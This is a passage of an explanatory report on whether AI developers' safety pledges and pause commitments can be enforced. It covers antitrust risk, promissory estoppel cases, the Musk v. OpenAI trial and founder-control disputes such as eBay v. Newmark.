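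Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on loss. He argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that the limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. Loss measures only the first stage, so a company could stop just short of the limit there and then use reinforcement learning to make its model far more capable without changing the score.

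Comparing companies' scores is also difficult because models divide text into units differently. A model that gives a word a probability of one-sixteenth has a perplexity of 16 for that word if it treats the word as one unit. If it splits the word into two units and gives each a probability of one-quarter, its perplexity per unit is 4, although it predicts the word no better. Companies would have to agree on the text and the units before they could set a meaningful shared limit.

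These objections do not rule out a limit that combines loss with other measures, as Pachocki had proposed. The exchange has also led two rivals to publish figures that such companies usually keep secret. This is a small step towards letting each company observe the other, which a reciprocal pledge requires.

### Antitrust law

American companies that promise one another to slow down also risk breaking competition law. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Earlier that month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei had called for AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly.

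Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that independently make the same choice do not break it. A pledge that depends on rivals, such as "We will pause if they pause," is easier to keep than an unconditional promise, but it looks more like one half of an agreement. Pachocki's suggestion that each company adopt the limits individually reduces the legal risk, though it leaves each company freer to abandon them.

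Good intentions may not be a sufficient defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. An agreement to delay better models because racing is unsafe could meet the same objection. A shared method of testing models would be easier to defend, since it does not by itself limit what anyone sells.

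Courts and regulators have reason to be wary of agreements between competitors to slow down a technology, because they can protect profits at the public's expense. In 1969, the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled. AI developers that agree to release models less often may face less pressure to improve them or cut prices.

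Amodei has asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about such an exemption. Most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Guidance would be quicker to get than legislation, and the Justice Department already issues letters telling companies whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. But such a letter does not bind private plaintiffs, so subscribers could still sue. Only legislation could reliably remove that risk. Congress could limit the protection, for example by covering agreements on safeguards and pauses but not on prices, and only while a public authority supervises them.

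## Promissory estoppel: can those who relied on a pledge enforce it?

Someone who takes a job or gives money because of a developer's pledge may have no contract that covers the pledge. American courts can still enforce it under promissory estoppel, a doctrine that can make a promise binding because someone reasonably relied on it. Courts have applied the doctrine to companies' informal promises for decades, and have ruled much more favorably for individuals who obtained a specific assurance than for communities that relied on a general one.

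### What a claimant has to show

The usual statement of the doctrine is section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of contract law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It is not a statute, but many state courts follow it. Under the text, reproduced in H2O's *Restatement (2d) 90 Promise Reasonably Inducing Action or Forbearance*, a claim has four elements:

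1. The defendant made a promise.
2. The defendant should reasonably have expected the promise to lead the claimant, or a third person, to do something or hold back from doing something.
3. The promise did have that effect.
4. Only enforcement would avoid an injustice.

Many claims fail on the first element because, in most states, the promise must be as clear as an offer that could have led to an ordinary contract. Judge O'Scannlain (2009) explained this standard in *Barnes v. Yahoo!, Inc.*, which concerned Yahoo's promise to a woman whose former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her.

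Section 90 also lets the court limit the remedy "as justice requires". Suppose a company promises someone a job paying $150,000 a year, and the person spends $10,000 on moving before the company withdraws the offer. A court could award the lost earnings, to put the person where they would be if the company had kept its promise, or only the $10,000, to put them back where they started. O'Scannlain noted that American courts have done both.

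Under section 90, a promise to give money to a charity is binding even if the charity cannot prove that it relied on the promise. Abely (2022), in *The Uncertain Role of Reliance in the Enforcement of Charitable Subscriptions*, describes this as a departure from the traditional requirement of reliance and finds the Restatement's guidance conflicting. If an AI company promised $50 million to an independent safety charity, the charity could use this rule in states that accept it. The rule would not have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team, because a promise of computing power to a company's own staff is not a gift to charity. It also does not help a donor whose charity changes its plans.

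### Youngstown and Ypsilanti

In 1977, rumours spread that United States Steel would close two old mills in Youngstown, Ohio, which employed 3,500 people. The local superintendent told workers over a telephone hotline that the company had no immediate plans to close the mills, but that the mills' future was "absolutely dependent upon their being profit-makers". Over the next two years, managers repeatedly congratulated the workers on making the mills profitable. In June 1979, the company's chairman said on television that it had no plans to shut them.

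The workers had responded by raising productivity, and their unions had accepted merged jobs and less convenient shifts. One man bought a house that November and heard about the closure on his car radio as he drove home from the bank.

The trial judge rejected the workers' claim on three grounds. He found no definite promise, he thought the statements came from employees and public relations staff rather than company officers, and he found that the mills had never met the condition of being profitable. In *Local 1330, United Steel Workers of America v. United States Steel Corporation*, Chief Judge Edwards (1980) upheld the decision on the third ground and did not decide the rest of the estoppel argument.

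Whether the mills were profitable depended on the definition of profit. The workers subtracted only the direct costs of making steel from revenue and projected a surplus of $32.4 million for 1980. The company also subtracted costs such as depreciation and administration, and projected a loss of $9.4 million. The workers pointed out that local managers had used the direct-cost measure when they set the target and announced that the mills had reached it. Judge Edwards nevertheless held that the workers could not reasonably have expected the company to keep the mills open on that basis. The trial judge had said that he might have had to choose between the definitions if the promise had been in a written contract. Because the promise was oral and ambiguous, he accepted the company's definition, which he considered reasonable. He saw no sign that the company had adopted it in bad faith.

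General Motors won a similar case on appeal in Michigan. In 1984 and 1988, Ypsilanti Township halved some of the company's taxes for twelve years to support investment at its Willow Run plant. At a public hearing in 1988, the plant manager said that, with "favorable market demand", the project would allow the plant to "maintain continuous employment". Three years later, after heavy losses and weak sales, General Motors announced that it would move the plant's car production to Texas. A trial judge found that the company had broken a promise and ordered it not to move the production elsewhere.

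The Michigan Court of Appeals reversed that order in *Ypsilanti Township v. General Motors Corp* (1993). It regarded the manager's words as the kind of hope a company naturally expresses when it wants a tax break. State law even required applicants to certify that their projects were likely to create or preserve jobs.

The judges added that even if General Motors had made a promise, the township could not reasonably have relied on it. Several people at the hearing had complained that the company was promising nothing, and no board member contradicted them. The board then approved the tax break without asking for a commitment. AI developers could make a similar argument, since critics often point out publicly that safety policies are voluntary. Reasonable reliance on a pledge becomes harder to claim as more people learn that the company can rewrite it.

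### Promises that got further in court

In 1982, while helping a Republican campaign in Minnesota, Dan Cohen offered two newspapers court records about a rival candidate if they kept his identity as the source secret. Their reporters agreed, but their editors overruled them and published Cohen's name. His employer fired him the same day.

A jury awarded Cohen $200,000 for his losses. Minnesota's Supreme Court at first threw out the award, holding that the two sides had not been thinking of a binding contract and that enforcing the promise through estoppel would violate the newspapers' freedom of the press. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed on the second point, five to four, in *Cohen v. Cowles Media Co.* (1991). It reasoned that promissory estoppel applies to everyone and that the newspapers had chosen for themselves what to promise.

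When the case returned to Minnesota, Justice Simonett (1992), in *Cohen v. Cowles Media Co*, restored the $200,000. The reporters' promise was clear, and Cohen had handed over the documents because of it. On the question of injustice, Simonett gave weight to the newspapers' own belief that they should keep such promises. Their editors admitted they had never broken one before or since. He also noted that the newspapers had shown no compelling need to break this one.

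Under this reasoning, an AI developer's promise could be enforceable even if nobody thought of it as a contract, and the developer's own statements about how seriously it takes its pledges could count against it. But a developer that broke a pledge in order to fix an urgent security flaw might be able to show the compelling need that the newspapers lacked.

In the Yahoo case, Cecilia Barnes had written to the company several times about the fake profiles, which included nude photographs and her work contact details. The day before a local news programme was due to report on the profiles, Yahoo's director of communications phoned her. The director said she would personally take Barnes's statements to the responsible division and that "they would take care of it". About two months later the profiles were still online, and Barnes sued.

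Yahoo relied on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. O'Scannlain held that the section protected Yahoo from the claim that it had been careless about removing the profiles, but not from the claim that it had broken a promise. He left open whether Barnes would win. In December 2009, according to the Digital Media Law Project, the trial court refused to dismiss the estoppel claim.

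The Yolo case concerned a safety promise to the public. Yolo, an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers, told new users it would ban abusive people and reveal the identities of those who sent harassing messages. It had about ten million active users and at most ten staff. The plaintiffs, three bullied children and the estate of a fourth who had died, alleged that Yolo never revealed anyone's identity. They sued for product defects and for misrepresentation, which concerns statements that were false when the company made them.

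Judge Siler (2024), in *Estate of Bride v. YOLO Tech., Inc*, allowed only the misrepresentation claims to proceed. Section 230 did not bar them because they rested on Yolo's own promise. He doubted that Yolo, with so few staff, had ever meant to keep that promise, but he left the company free to argue that it had not intended the plaintiffs to rely on its words or that it had addressed them to bullies.

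The plaintiffs lost even though Yolo had stopped defending the case. The trial judge, quoted by Goldman (2026) in *The YOLO Remand Shows Why the 9th Circuit Should Stop Carving Up Section 230*, found that terms such as "harassing messages" and "inappropriate usage" were too vague to enforce, that the warnings were addressed to bullies rather than victims, and that the plaintiffs' reliance was not justified. The judge refused to let them try a third time, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Anonymous Messaging App Escapes Deceptive Ad Suit Over Bullying* (2026).

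Unlike the other plaintiffs, Cohen and Barnes each received a direct, individual assurance about one act from a company that knew their situation. Cohen had also refused to hand over his documents without that assurance. Neither assurance depended on a condition that the company could define for itself, such as profitability or inappropriate usage. Hardship does not explain the different results, because the Youngstown workers and the Yolo plaintiffs suffered at least as much as Cohen, and the workers had also done a great deal in reliance on the company's words.

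Cohen also asked only for money. The steelworkers and the township wanted judges to control where a company made its products, a much larger step for a court to take based on a few remarks.

### Four people who relied on a promise to pause

Suppose an AI developer publishes the pledge "We will pause if safeguards are not ready." Two years later it releases a new model, although several of its engineers believe the safeguards are unfinished. Four people want to sue.

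| Plaintiff | What they did because of the pledge | Loss they could claim |
|---|---|---|
| Donor | Gave $10 million to the developer, which was then a nonprofit | Up to $10 million |
| Employee | Left a job paying $400,000 a year for one paying $300,000 | $200,000 over two years |
| Business customer | Spent $2 million building a service on the developer's models | Whatever part of the $2 million was wasted |
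| Member of the public | Felt reassured | None caused by relying on the pledge |

The wording is a problem for all four. "We will" is firmer than anything General Motors said at the hearing, but the sentence leaves open whether the company would pause training or only release, for how long, and who decides what "ready" means. If the developer has a reasonable definition and applied it honestly, a judge could accept it, as the judge in the steel case did. The plaintiffs would have a stronger case if the pledge named a test that had plainly not been met.

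The donor has the best claim if the gift depended on a private assurance. Imagine that she refused to pay until the chief executive wrote to her that the developer would pause, and explained what that meant. She would then be in much the same position as Cohen, and might even have a contract. If she merely read the policy and made a gift to support the developer's general mission, she would struggle to prove that the sentence made the difference. A judge may also see her claim as an attempt to supervise a charity, which is normally the attorney general's job. The Herzog Foundation lost for that reason, although it was suing over a restriction on its gift rather than its own reliance. (Musk's claims against OpenAI also involve assurances to an early funder.)

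Reliance is easy for the employee to prove, since changing jobs is a definite act that a recruiter hopes to bring about. In a comparable Minnesota case, reported in ABA Journal's *Promise to Pay for Law School is Enforceable*, a woman gave up a job paying $45,000 a year because a neighbour had promised to pay for her to attend law school. The state's appeal court upheld a judgment of $87,000 in her favour. However, her neighbour admitted making the promise, and it was about her own tuition, whereas an AI company's promise to pause is mainly about protecting people other than the employee.

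The employee may also have no net loss. If her shares in the company have gained $1 million in value, she is better off than if she had stayed in her old job. Her employment agreement may state that it replaces all earlier assurances, which would make reliance on a recruiter's words harder to defend. The cases are less clear about whether the recruiter could commit the company. The trial judge in the steel company case discounted statements by people who were not company officers, but the Minnesota newspapers had to pay for breaking promises that their reporters made and their editors rejected.

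A business customer is usually best placed to demand a proper contract, so its claim is weaker if it did not. Courts rarely use promissory estoppel to add a term to a written agreement that already deals with the same subject. In the steel case, Edwards called a full analysis of estoppel alongside the union's existing contract a "formidable task" and avoided it. The customer's claim is strongest if it asked about a particular model before any agreement existed, received a clear written answer and spent money because of it. The customer must also have suffered a loss, and it has suffered none if the service works well on a model that the developer released too early.

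Members of the public, whom the pledge was meant to protect, have the weakest claim. Section 90 covers reliance by a "third person", so the developer need not have spoken to them directly. But they must have done something, or refrained from doing something, because of the pledge, and feeling safer does not count. Someone the model later injures may be able to sue for negligence, but would have the same claim if the developer had promised nothing. The people of Youngstown tried to avoid this difficulty by arguing that decades of dependence had given the community a property right in the steel industry. Judge Edwards found no law to support that argument and left the question of plant closures to legislatures.

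A government that delays regulation because developers have pledged to act safely has given up something definite on the public's behalf. Ypsilanti Township had also given up something definite, but it lost its case because it had not obtained a clear commitment in return.

### Living documents and the right to amend

The wording of most safety policies makes all four claims harder to make. O'Scannlain observed that a general policy of monitoring a website would not amount to an enforceable promise, and that a company could easily avoid liability by disclaiming an intention to be bound. Anthropic comes close to such a disclaimer when it calls its policy a living document. A reserved right to amend has a similar effect, because it turns "we will pause" into "we will pause unless we first change this policy". Someone who knows the company has reserved that right cannot easily claim to have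 relied on the stricter version.

But a developer's right to amend a policy does not clearly excuse breaking it while it is still in force. Suppose the policy requires board approval and public notice for any change. If the developer releases a model in breach of the policy on Monday and amends the policy on Friday, an employee can argue that she relied at least on the developer following its own procedure. That argument fails if the developer follows the procedure and amends the policy before the release.

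A personal assurance can also be more binding than the policy behind it. Yahoo's general rules for handling complaints would not have supported Barnes's claim, but the phone call could. Similarly, a chief executive who tells a hesitant recruit "we will never drop the promise to pause" has arguably made a new promise, with no reserved right to amend it. A claimant would need evidence of having received such an assurance about Anthropic's policy, and general talk of a commitment to pause would probably be too vague to support a claim.

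### Why winning rarely brings a pause

Even a successful plaintiff would probably receive only money. Cohen's $200,000 compensated him for his losses but could not make his name secret again. An AI case would usually come too late as well, because outsiders tend to learn only after a model's release that its developer skipped a safeguard.

The sums are also small beside the developer's gain. In the earlier example of a company that relied on its reputation, a delay cost $6 billion. Suppose that the donor recovers all $10 million, the customer recovers $2 million and 40 employees recover $200,000 each. The total is

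10 + 2 + (40 × 0.2) = $20 million,

or one-third of 1% of the cost of the delay. A company that cared only about money would release the model and pay. Damages measure what the plaintiffs lost by relying on the pledge and leave out the danger to everyone else, which was the reason for the pledge. Awarding the plaintiffs the full value of the promise would hardly change that, because a court would have to put a price on what a pause was worth to each of them personally.

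An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, could in principle enforce the pause itself. The township won an injunction but lost it on appeal. Judges are reluctant to grant injunctions when money would be an adequate remedy or when they would have to supervise a complicated business. A temporary order is more plausible. The judge in the steel case initially barred the company from closing the mills while he heard evidence on a fast schedule, and a similar order could hold back a model for some weeks. But someone would have to learn of the planned release in time and convince a judge that the claim was strong enough.

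### Would developers promise less?

The simple case for enforcing more of these promises is that a developer gains recruits, customers and goodwill from a pledge, and it is unfair to let it keep those benefits while those who relied on the pledge bear the losses. Siler warned against giving technology companies an immunity that other businesses lack when they break promises. In *Ninth Circuit Recognizes Section 230 Not a Get-Out-of-Jail-Free Card* (2024), the privacy group EPIC, which had filed a brief in the case, called the decision crucial for users.

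Eric Goldman (2024), in *When It Comes to Section 230, the Ninth Circuit is a Chaos Agent*, argued that the Yolo ruling would let people sue over almost anything a website tells its users, and that companies would face higher legal costs even when they won. Siler had already denied that every breach of a company's own terms would now support a claim. Each has a point, since the Yolo plaintiffs' weak claim did fail, but only after another 21 months of litigation.

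Companies can avoid that expense by saying less. After the Yahoo ruling, the law firm Proskauer cautioned website operators in *Barnes v. Yahoo Opinion on Remand* (2009) not to let employees make promises they can't keep. That shows what lawyers advise, but not how many companies said less as a result.

Whether silence would be a loss depends on which developers stay silent. Suppose a pledge is worth 2 units to a developer, and a court that finds a breach makes the developer pay 8. A careful developer would break the pledge 5% of the time and a careless one 60% of the time. If courts never make mistakes, the careful developer expects to pay 0.4 and makes the pledge, while the careless one expects to pay 4.8 and stays silent. Enforcement then makes pledges more informative, because only careful developers make them.

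Now let e be the chance that a court wrongly finds a breach when the developer kept its word. The careful developer expects to pay

8 × (0.05 + 0.95e),

which exceeds 2 once e is above about 21%. Beyond that point, both developers stay silent. Mistakes are much more likely with a pledge to release only "safe" models than with a pledge to wait until a named laboratory has completed a named test. Wider enforcement is therefore easier to justify for precise pledges. Applying it to vague ones could discourage promises that do some good without a court, such as the policy under which Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards in cases of doubt.

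A developer could remove much of this uncertainty by stating whether it intends a pledge to be legally binding and who may enforce it. Charities and their donors have the same option, but *Charitable Pledges* found that standard pledge forms usually leave the question open, although a form could describe the pledge as binding or let the donor revoke it at any time. If a developer marked its promise to pause as revocable, recruits and donors would know how far to rely on it before they gave anything up.

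## Founders in court: Musk v. OpenAI and earlier disputes

Elon Musk sued OpenAI as a donor, saying he had relied on private assurances from its other founders. He lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late, and no court has decided whether OpenAI broke a promise to him.

### Why founders leave terms unwritten

At a hearing in February 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers asked why Musk had put tens of millions of dollars into OpenAI without a written contract. His lawyer answered that the relationship between Musk and Sam Altman had been "built on trust". According to Fortune (2025), the judge remarked that this was a lot of money to invest "on a handshake".

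Founders who trust each other may take a request for a contract as an insult, and they rarely know what their organisation will need. OpenAI's founders, for example, became increasingly worried in 2017, two years after they started, that donations could not pay for the AI they wanted to build. Musk could also enforce his wishes without a contract by threatening to stop his donations of $5 million a quarter. That threat stopped working once OpenAI could raise money elsewhere.

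Courts sometimes enforce agreements that founders never wrote down. In *Holmes v. Lerner* (1999), a California appeal court upheld a partnership that two friends had formed in conversation. Sandra Lerner, a co-founder of Cisco, and Patricia Holmes came up with an unusual colour of nail polish. Lerner suggested starting a company and Holmes agreed. Holmes then worked unpaid on what became the cosmetics brand Urban Decay, but Lerner later denied that they were partners. Although the two had never discussed how to divide the profits, the court held that people can become partners simply by agreeing to run a business together.

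Holmes had two advantages over a founder who wants to enforce a mission. When partners have not agreed on shares, partnership law divides profits equally, but no default rule sets how long a charity must keep its structure. Her conduct was also good evidence of the agreement, since few people work for months on someone else's business for nothing. A large donation is weaker evidence, because people give to charities both with and without conditions.

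### What OpenAI's founders told each other

In June 2015, Altman e-mailed Musk a plan for a nonprofit AI laboratory that would work "for the good of the world". Musk replied, "Agree on all." The founding documents that followed said OpenAI was "not organized for the private gain of any person" and would seek to open-source its technology "when applicable".

By 2017 the founders were discussing alternatives to OpenAI's nonprofit structure. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever appeared to favour a for-profit affiliate, while Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, which would serve as its "cash cow". On 20 September Musk lost patience and wrote, "Either go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit." He added that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made "a firm commitment to stay". Altman replied the next day, "i remain enthusiastic about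 the non-profit structure!"

Musk had asked for a commitment, but the reply expressed only enthusiasm. Brockman gave similar assurances, saying that he would like to continue with the nonprofit structure and, in January 2018, that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit. None of these messages specified how long OpenAI would stay a nonprofit or what it would do if it ran short of money.

Brockman's private notes from November 2017 are more damaging. He wrote that he did not want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a social purpose.) In Gonzalez Rogers (2026), *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the judge thought a jury could read the notes as evidence of intent to deceive. Brockman may also have been trying to avoid making a promise he might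 not keep.

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 but kept paying its office rent until September 2020. The judge put his donations at more than $44 million in one order and at about $38 million in a later one.

### From promissory estoppel to charitable trust

Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court on 29 February 2024, alleging that it had broken a "Founding Agreement" to remain a nonprofit and share its technology. His claims included breach of contract and promissory estoppel. OpenAI replied that no founding agreement existed. Musk withdrew the case in June, a day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it, so no judge ruled on the estoppel claim.

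Musk sued again on 5 August 2024, this time in federal court. The case grew to 26 claims against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman, Microsoft and others, the most important of which was breach of charitable trust. Musk alleged that he had given the money for a specific charitable purpose and that OpenAI was legally bound to keep using it for that purpose.

Musk's change of legal theory greatly increased the amount he could seek. Under promissory estoppel, a court might have given him his donations back, but a trust claim can also recover what the trustee gained by misusing the property. Musk's expert traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to the donations, about 3,500 times the $38 million he gave.

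Musk asked the court to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company while the case continued, so he had to show that he was likely to win. Judge Gonzalez Rogers denied the request in March 2025 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*). She called the question of whether a charitable trust existed a "toss-up". She found the e-mails "highly suggestive" and rejected OpenAI's argument that there was no evidence it had sought donations on these terms. But nobody had drawn up a gift document, and there was evidence that Musk himself had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit.

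The order partly favoured Musk. The judge accepted that using tax-subsidised donations to fund a charity's conversion into a business would do irreparable harm, and offered an early trial. But she noted that Musk had weakened his case in February 2025, when he and other investors offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets.

Two months later, Gonzalez Rogers (2025), in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, decided which claims could continue. She dismissed the claim that e-mails from 2015 to 2019 formed an express contract, one stated in words. She kept the claim for an implied contract, which people can create by their conduct. As The Volokh Conspiracy's *Elon Musk's Case Against OpenAI Can Go Forward, as to Some Claims* explains, the judge was deciding only whether Musk's allegations, if true, would support a claim, not whether OpenAI had made such a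 contract.

She also rejected a claim that OpenAI had misled Musk through false advertising. OpenAI had announced in December 2015 that it would benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Musk had agreed to fund the project six months earlier and had helped write the announcement, so he could not credibly claim it had persuaded him. Other founders would face the same difficulty with a public pledge they had helped draft.

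Musk's implied-contract claim never reached a jury. The judge required him to choose between overlapping claims, and in October 2025 he dropped the contract claim in favour of unjust enrichment, a claim that someone has unfairly kept a benefit at another's expense.

That month, OpenAI (2025) asked for judgment without a trial. It argued that Musk had made an ordinary gift for its general purposes, which does not create a trust. Musk said he had attached the conditions that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and be open source. On 15 January 2026, Gonzalez Rogers ordered a trial. She held that a condition can create a trust even if it matches what the charity already does, as a gift to a research hospital "to support medical research" can. Whether Musk had attached any conditions was a disputed fact.

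### Can a donor sue?

OpenAI also argued that Musk had no right to bring the trust claim. Under the traditional American rule, enforcing a charitable gift is mainly the attorney general's job. The Herzog Foundation lost its Connecticut case under this rule. The Restatement (Second) of Trusts, a 1959 summary of trust law, expressly excluded the settlor, the person who created the trust, from those who could sue to enforce it.

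California had moved away from that rule. In 1964 its Supreme Court let people with a "special interest" in a charity sue, partly because the attorney general could not police every charity alone. In 2005 an appeal court let a foundation sue the University of California, Los Angeles, over a surgery professorship. The foundation had said the professorship would move to another medical school if the university failed to meet the foundation's conditions. The Restatement (Third) of Trusts then listed settlors, the people or organizations that create trusts, among those who can sue. Gonzalez Rogers relied on this trend to give Musk standing.

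Most of Musk's donations had reached OpenAI through donor-advised funds. Such a fund legally owns the money it is given, and the donor recommends which charities should receive it. OpenAI argued that Musk had therefore given up any legal interest. The judge disagreed, because the funds had sent the money where Musk advised and his complaint was against the charity that received it. If she had accepted OpenAI's argument, many large donors would have lost the power to enforce the terms of their gifts.

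Musk lost the rights he might have had as an insider when he left OpenAI, and a founder who resigns in protest can lose standing the same way. Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former board member, tried to sue on OpenAI's behalf over alleged self-dealing. California law allows only a charity's current members, directors and officers, the attorney general, and people the attorney general authorises to bring that claim. Musk and Zilis had both left, and the attorney general had not answered their request for authorisation.

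Donor standing helps only a few people and does nothing for OpenAI's employees or the public. Other courts also need not follow a trial judge's ruling. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* presents the case as a sign of how hard it is to rely on private individuals to keep nonprofits to their purpose. Musk had founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023, so OpenAI could plausibly portray the lawsuit as an attack by a rival.

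### The trial

Musk narrowed the case again just before the trial. Mealey's reports in *2 Fraud Claims Dropped From Upcoming Musk-OpenAI Trial* (2026) that on 24 April 2026 the judge let him drop his claims of fraud and constructive fraud. Constructive fraud is misleading someone in breach of a duty of trust, even without meaning to deceive. That left claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment against OpenAI, and a claim that Microsoft had aided the breach.

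When Musk dropped his fraud claims, he said he wanted to focus on holding OpenAI to its charitable mission, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk drops fraud claims v. Sam Altman, OpenAI* (2026). By then he wanted any money recovered to go to OpenAI's nonprofit instead of to himself. The judge had already ruled out punitive damages because Musk no longer sought compensation, so Musk had less to gain from the fraud claims.

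The jury heard three weeks of testimony. Musk's lawyer compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. The jury's verdict was only advisory because both remaining claims sought remedies that a judge decides.

OpenAI said it had never promised Musk that it would keep the same structure permanently. Its lawyers argued that his donations had no conditions and that it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder (2026). Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control, stopped his regular funding when they refused, and sued only after OpenAI had succeeded and he had started a rival. Their lawyers also pointed out that the nonprofit's stake in the business was worth roughly $200 billion, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. That makes the nonprofit one of the richest charities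 in the world, although a charity can be rich without controlling its technology as its donors intended.

On 18 May, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They stopped at the first question on the verdict form, as reported in the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Gonzalez Rogers immediately adopted the finding and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Neither the judge nor the jury decided whether Musk's gifts had created a trust or whether OpenAI had broken one.

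Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). The court does not appear to have ruled yet. The trial judge suggested that he would find it difficult to win, because the jury had decided a question of fact on substantial evidence (Sharon Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Appeal courts correct errors of law much more readily than errors of fact. If Musk did win, he would probably get another trial, since there is no verdict on the promise itself for the court to restore.

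### When did the clock start?

Time limits for lawsuits protect people from defending themselves after memories have faded and documents have disappeared. In California, the limit was three years for Musk's trust claim and two years for unjust enrichment. The period normally starts when the claimant discovers the wrong or has reason to. The table applies the three-year limit to four possible starting dates.

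| Possible start | What happened | Last date to sue | Lawsuit of August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | Musk sent his ultimatum, in a year when he suspected he was being "swindled" | September 2020 | Almost four years late |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary | March 2022 | More than two years late |
| September 2020 | Musk made his last payment and wrote publicly that Microsoft had "essentially captured" OpenAI | September 2023 | Almost 11 months late |
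| January 2023 | Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion | January 2026 | In time |

Musk argued for the last date. He said OpenAI had changed gradually and its disclosures hid how much. In March 2019, for example, Altman told him that investors in the new subsidiary "should never expect a profit", but the cap on their returns was above $250 billion. OpenAI also moved all its employees and "substantially all" its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. The judge saw no evidence that Altman had told Musk about the intellectual property transfer or the details of the cap.

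OpenAI had evidence that Musk knew enough much earlier. Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft announcement the following March, and Musk answered neither. When the press reported the announcement, Musk asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the subsidiary. He could hardly claim afterwards that he had not known it existed. The harder question was whether he should have realized from this that OpenAI was abandoning its mission.

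Breaking a promise in small steps can protect a promisor from being sued, even when everyone can see the steps. Suppose a charity weakens a promise in five steps, two years apart. Each step does 2 units of harm to the donor's cause, and a lawsuit costs 5 units. If the donor has three years to sue over each step, a lawsuit can cover at most two steps, or 4 units of harm. Suing is therefore never worthwhile, although the five steps together do 10 units of harm. The donor does no better if the law treats the first step as a breach of the whole promise, because the time to sue runs out after three years, when only two steps have happened.

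A donor who foresaw all five steps would sue at the start, but a reassurance makes an early suit less likely. Musk received assurances in response to his 2017 ultimatum and kept paying. Those assurances were among his best evidence that OpenAI had made a promise, but they also gave him a reason to wait. Courts can excuse a delay that a defendant caused by misleading the claimant, but they are much less likely to do so once the claimant has facts that contradict the reassurance.

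AI developers' safety policies raise the same difficulty, because companies revise them often and usually in public. A published changelog helps outsiders hold a company to account, but it also gives them notice of the change, which can start the time limit for suing for anyone who relied on the earlier version.

### Craigslist and the limits of founder control

Musk was a donor trying to hold other founders to a mission. In *eBay Domestic Holdings v. Newmark* (2010), the founders' side controlled the company and wanted to protect its mission from an investor.

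Craigslist, a classified advertising site, charged for only a few kinds of listing. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, cared more about serving users than raising profits. In 2004 the auction company eBay bought 28.4% of the shares, and the two men held the rest. The shareholders' agreement allowed eBay to compete with craigslist, but eBay would lose some of its special rights if it did. In 2007 eBay launched a competing site in the United States.

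Newmark and Buckmaster responded with three measures:

- They staggered the elections to the board, which stopped eBay from electing a director with its minority of the votes.
- They adopted a "poison pill", a plan that would heavily dilute an outsider who built up a large stake.
- They offered extra shares to any shareholder who gave craigslist the first chance to buy that shareholder's stock. When eBay refused, its stake fell to 24.9%.

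The two men said they wanted to protect craigslist's culture, even after their deaths. The Delaware Court of Chancery, which specialises in company law, allowed the staggered board but cancelled the poison pill and the extra shares. Chancellor William Chandler did not doubt that the two men believed in their approach, but they had chosen to form an ordinary for-profit company and had sold part of it to an investor. In his view, the company's directors could not use a poison pill to defend a policy of not seeking economic value for shareholders.

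Newmark and Buckmaster could still keep most listings free, since together they held a majority and eBay could not remove them. But the ruling limited how they could protect the mission from a future owner. Their position would have been stronger if they had written the mission into the company's charter, or got eBay to agree to it, before selling the shares. The legal forms open to such founders have changed since 2010.

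### DeepMind's negotiations with Google

DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, asked for terms before they sold the London laboratory to Google in January 2014, reportedly for about £400 million. Google promised to set up an ethics board and not to put their technology to military use. In 2019, The Economist's magazine *1843* reported that the two companies had also signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which would give an ethics board control of any artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities) that DeepMind built.

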